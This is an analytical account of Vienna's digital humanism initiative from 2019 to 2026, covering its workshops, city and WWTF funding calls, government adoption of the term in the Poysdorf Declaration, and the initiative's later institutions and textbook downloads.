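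The book is free to read online because Vienna's culture department, WWTF, the Austrian foreign ministry, a research centre at Berkeley and a research group at TU Wien paid for it. The editors wrote that the group was still building its theory, and they asked who would bring about change. Their answer, the citizens of the world, adds little to what the manifesto said.

### The March 2022 workshop and the roadmap

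The postponed fourth workshop took place on 3 and 4 March 2022. The speakers at the 2019 workshop had all been academics, apart from one research policymaker. According to the programme published by TU Wien, the 2022 workshop had a session on putting digital humanism into practice that included Alexandra Ebert of the software company mostly.ai and Konstantinos Karachalios of the IEEE Standards Association. Dietmar Schabus of Wiener Stadtwerke, the city's utility company, spoke about applying an IEEE scheme for certifying the ethics of AI systems to the City of Vienna. This was an improvement, since a utility can change the software it buys or builds, but the large platforms, the main target of the manifesto's criticism, still had no speaker.

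Other sessions covered teaching, research and similar initiatives abroad. Austria's ambassador to UNESCO, Claudia Reinprecht, spoke about digital humanism from the organisation's point of view, a year before it set up a chair in the subject with TU Wien.

Lynda Hardman, Paul Timmers and Erich Prem moderated the last hour and a half, which was about a research roadmap. Prem and colleagues published a digital humanism roadmap the same year, which he later used as a source for his account of the field's principles. In 2022 WWTF and the Vienna Business Agency ran a separate funding call named "Digital Humanism Roadmaps". According to WWTF, it was meant to help Viennese companies and research organisations build digital humanism into their strategies.

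### Research money

The first funding came from the city, whose May 2019 call offered €320,000 in total, attracted 73 proposals and led to nine grants. Two went to Werthner's research unit, one for DigHumHub and the other for a project led by Julia Neidhardt to build a tool that measures emotional polarisation in online media coverage of public figures. The city budgeted at least €500,000 for another call in 2020.

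WWTF's programme was much larger. WWTF dates its first digital humanism call to 2020, when it invited proposals, and Prem dates the same call to 2021. According to WWTF, its jury met in April 2021 and its board approved the projects on 26 May 2021.

| Call | Funder | Initial proposals | Projects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | City of Vienna | 73 | 9 | €320,000 |
| 2020 | WWTF, with the city and Lower Austria | 99 | 9 | €3,593,680 |
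| 2023 | WWTF | 60 | 6 | €3,500,000 |
| 2026 | WWTF | Not announced | Decision due at the end of December 2026 | Not announced |

The 2020 call required computer scientists to work with researchers from the humanities, social sciences or arts. WWTF had announced at least €2 million, with €200,000 to €400,000 for an ordinary project, but eventually spent far more. It excluded companies from funding and told applicants it did not want quick fixes. It also asked them to be constructive instead of offering only fundamental criticism, which suited its aim of making Vienna a recognised centre for the subject.

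Many applicants misunderstood what WWTF wanted. *Digital Humanism Call 2020*, a presentation by Strassnig and Lasinger (2020) for applicants who reached the second round, lists the main reasons for rejection apart from quality. Some teams were not interdisciplinary enough, some only wanted to build a tool, and some had proposed digital humanities projects. More than a year after the manifesto, researchers in Vienna were still confusing digital humanism with digital humanities.

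Four of the eight jurors also sat on the initiative's programme committee: Sally Wyatt, who chaired the jury, Manfred Hauswirth, James Larus and Edward Lee. The last three had co-written the manifesto. This gave the initiative's members considerable influence over what counted as digital humanism in Vienna. As safeguards, every full proposal needed at least two reviews from abroad, and the city had no say in the selection. The overlap was also hard to avoid in a small new field. Still, the call is better evidence of close cooperation between WWTF and the initiative than of independent support from outside experts.

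The second-round projects listed in WWTF's *Informations- und Kommunikationstechnologie 2023* include one on algorithms that let citizens decide how to spend public budgets, one on how authoritarian regimes suppress social media, and one in which artists explore collective memory through role-play with AI language models.

WWTF's current call, *ICT26 Digital Humanism / Call Specifications*, particularly encourages research on subjects with few specialists in Vienna, such as the economics of platforms. Strassnig and colleagues identified the same gap in 2019. Two rounds of funding and about €7 million have evidently not closed it, even though the manifesto lists monopolies first among its concerns.

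### Governments adopt the term

Prem notes that Austria's coalition agreement of January 2020, between the conservative People's Party and the Greens, lists digital humanism as a topic. It predates the initiative's online events, so only the workshop, the manifesto and the city's campaign could have influenced it.

On 30 June 2021 the foreign ministers of Austria, the Czech Republic and Slovakia signed the Poysdorf Declaration on Digital Humanism. They met in the Slavkov (or Austerlitz) format, through which the three countries have cooperated since 2015. According to Vitt, the ministers acknowledged the opportunities of digital technology, condemned its use for disinformation and called for human-centred technologies that respect human rights. The Czech minister, Jakub Kulhánek, said that technology should serve people and not the other way around, which is almost exactly the slogan of the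 2019 workshop. Vitt described shared aims and mentioned no new laws or spending.

The three governments followed it up. According to the Council of the European Union's *High-level workshop on "Digital Humanism and Artificial Intelligence"* (2022), a note from their delegations, they and Slovenia circulated a paper in January 2022 on a human rights-based approach to new technologies. They then held a workshop in Brussels with WWTF on 3 March 2022, the same day that the initiative's own workshop, also supported by WWTF, opened in Vienna. The overlap suggests that the diplomats and the academics were not planning together very closely. Prem notes that the EU also asked for a project on digital humanism in its research programme for 2023 and 2024.

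### What the city had already begun

The manifesto did not cause the city's programme. The city had commissioned its study in 2018 and helped to pay for the workshop. Its first research call dates from May 2019, the same month as the manifesto, so officials can hardly have budgeted and written the call in response. That November the city's science officer, Daniel Löcker, argued in the newspaper Der Standard for a digital humanism based on the values of the Enlightenment. When applicants asked about the city's role in the 2020 call, WWTF replied that the city was working on its own framework and wanted digital humanism to be part of its brand, and described TU Wien as "another driver".

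The initiative itself created the lectures, workshops, essay book and network of scholars, largely with public money. At least part of a fellowship programme at the Institute for Human Sciences (IWM) in Vienna is also its work. According to the IWM's *Digital Humanism Opening Event*, the institute and the federal climate ministry started the programme together, the ministry pays for it, and the IWM runs it in cooperation with Werthner.

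The Poysdorf Declaration is harder to attribute to the initiative. The Austrian foreign ministry donated to the essay book, so it knew the group. But Vitt, who describes the initiative in her report, doesn't say it played any part in the declaration. She was writing for the faculty that hosts the initiative, so she had good reason to mention one. The ministers most likely took up a term that the city, WWTF and TU Wien had all been promoting for two years.

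### The initiative today

The initiative is now one of several organisations working under the same name. TU Wien has had a UNESCO Chair on Digital Humanism since 2023, held by Peter Knees with Julia Neidhardt as co-chair. A separate association, with Prem as its president, organised a large public conference in Vienna in May 2025 with support from EUDHIT, according to the Digital Humanism Conference (2025). The initiative held its first research conference that November. In June 2026 Central European University (2026) announced it was founding a Center for Digital Humanism Vienna with TU Wien, the University of Vienna and WU Vienna, the city's business university. The initiative's most widely distributed product is a free textbook, *Introduction to Digital Humanism*, which went online in December 2023. OFAI's *New Book "Introduction to Digital Humanism" now available in print and online*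 (2024) reported about 80,000 downloads within weeks, and TU Wien's *One Million Downloads for Introduction to Digital Humanism* (2026) announced the millionth in March 2026. The older essay book had reached 824,000 by then, according to bidt's *History, impact, and future of the Digital Humanism movement* (2026). Hardman, an academic quoted in TU Wien's announcement, spoke of a million readers, but this overstates the readership because some people download a book more than once or never open it.
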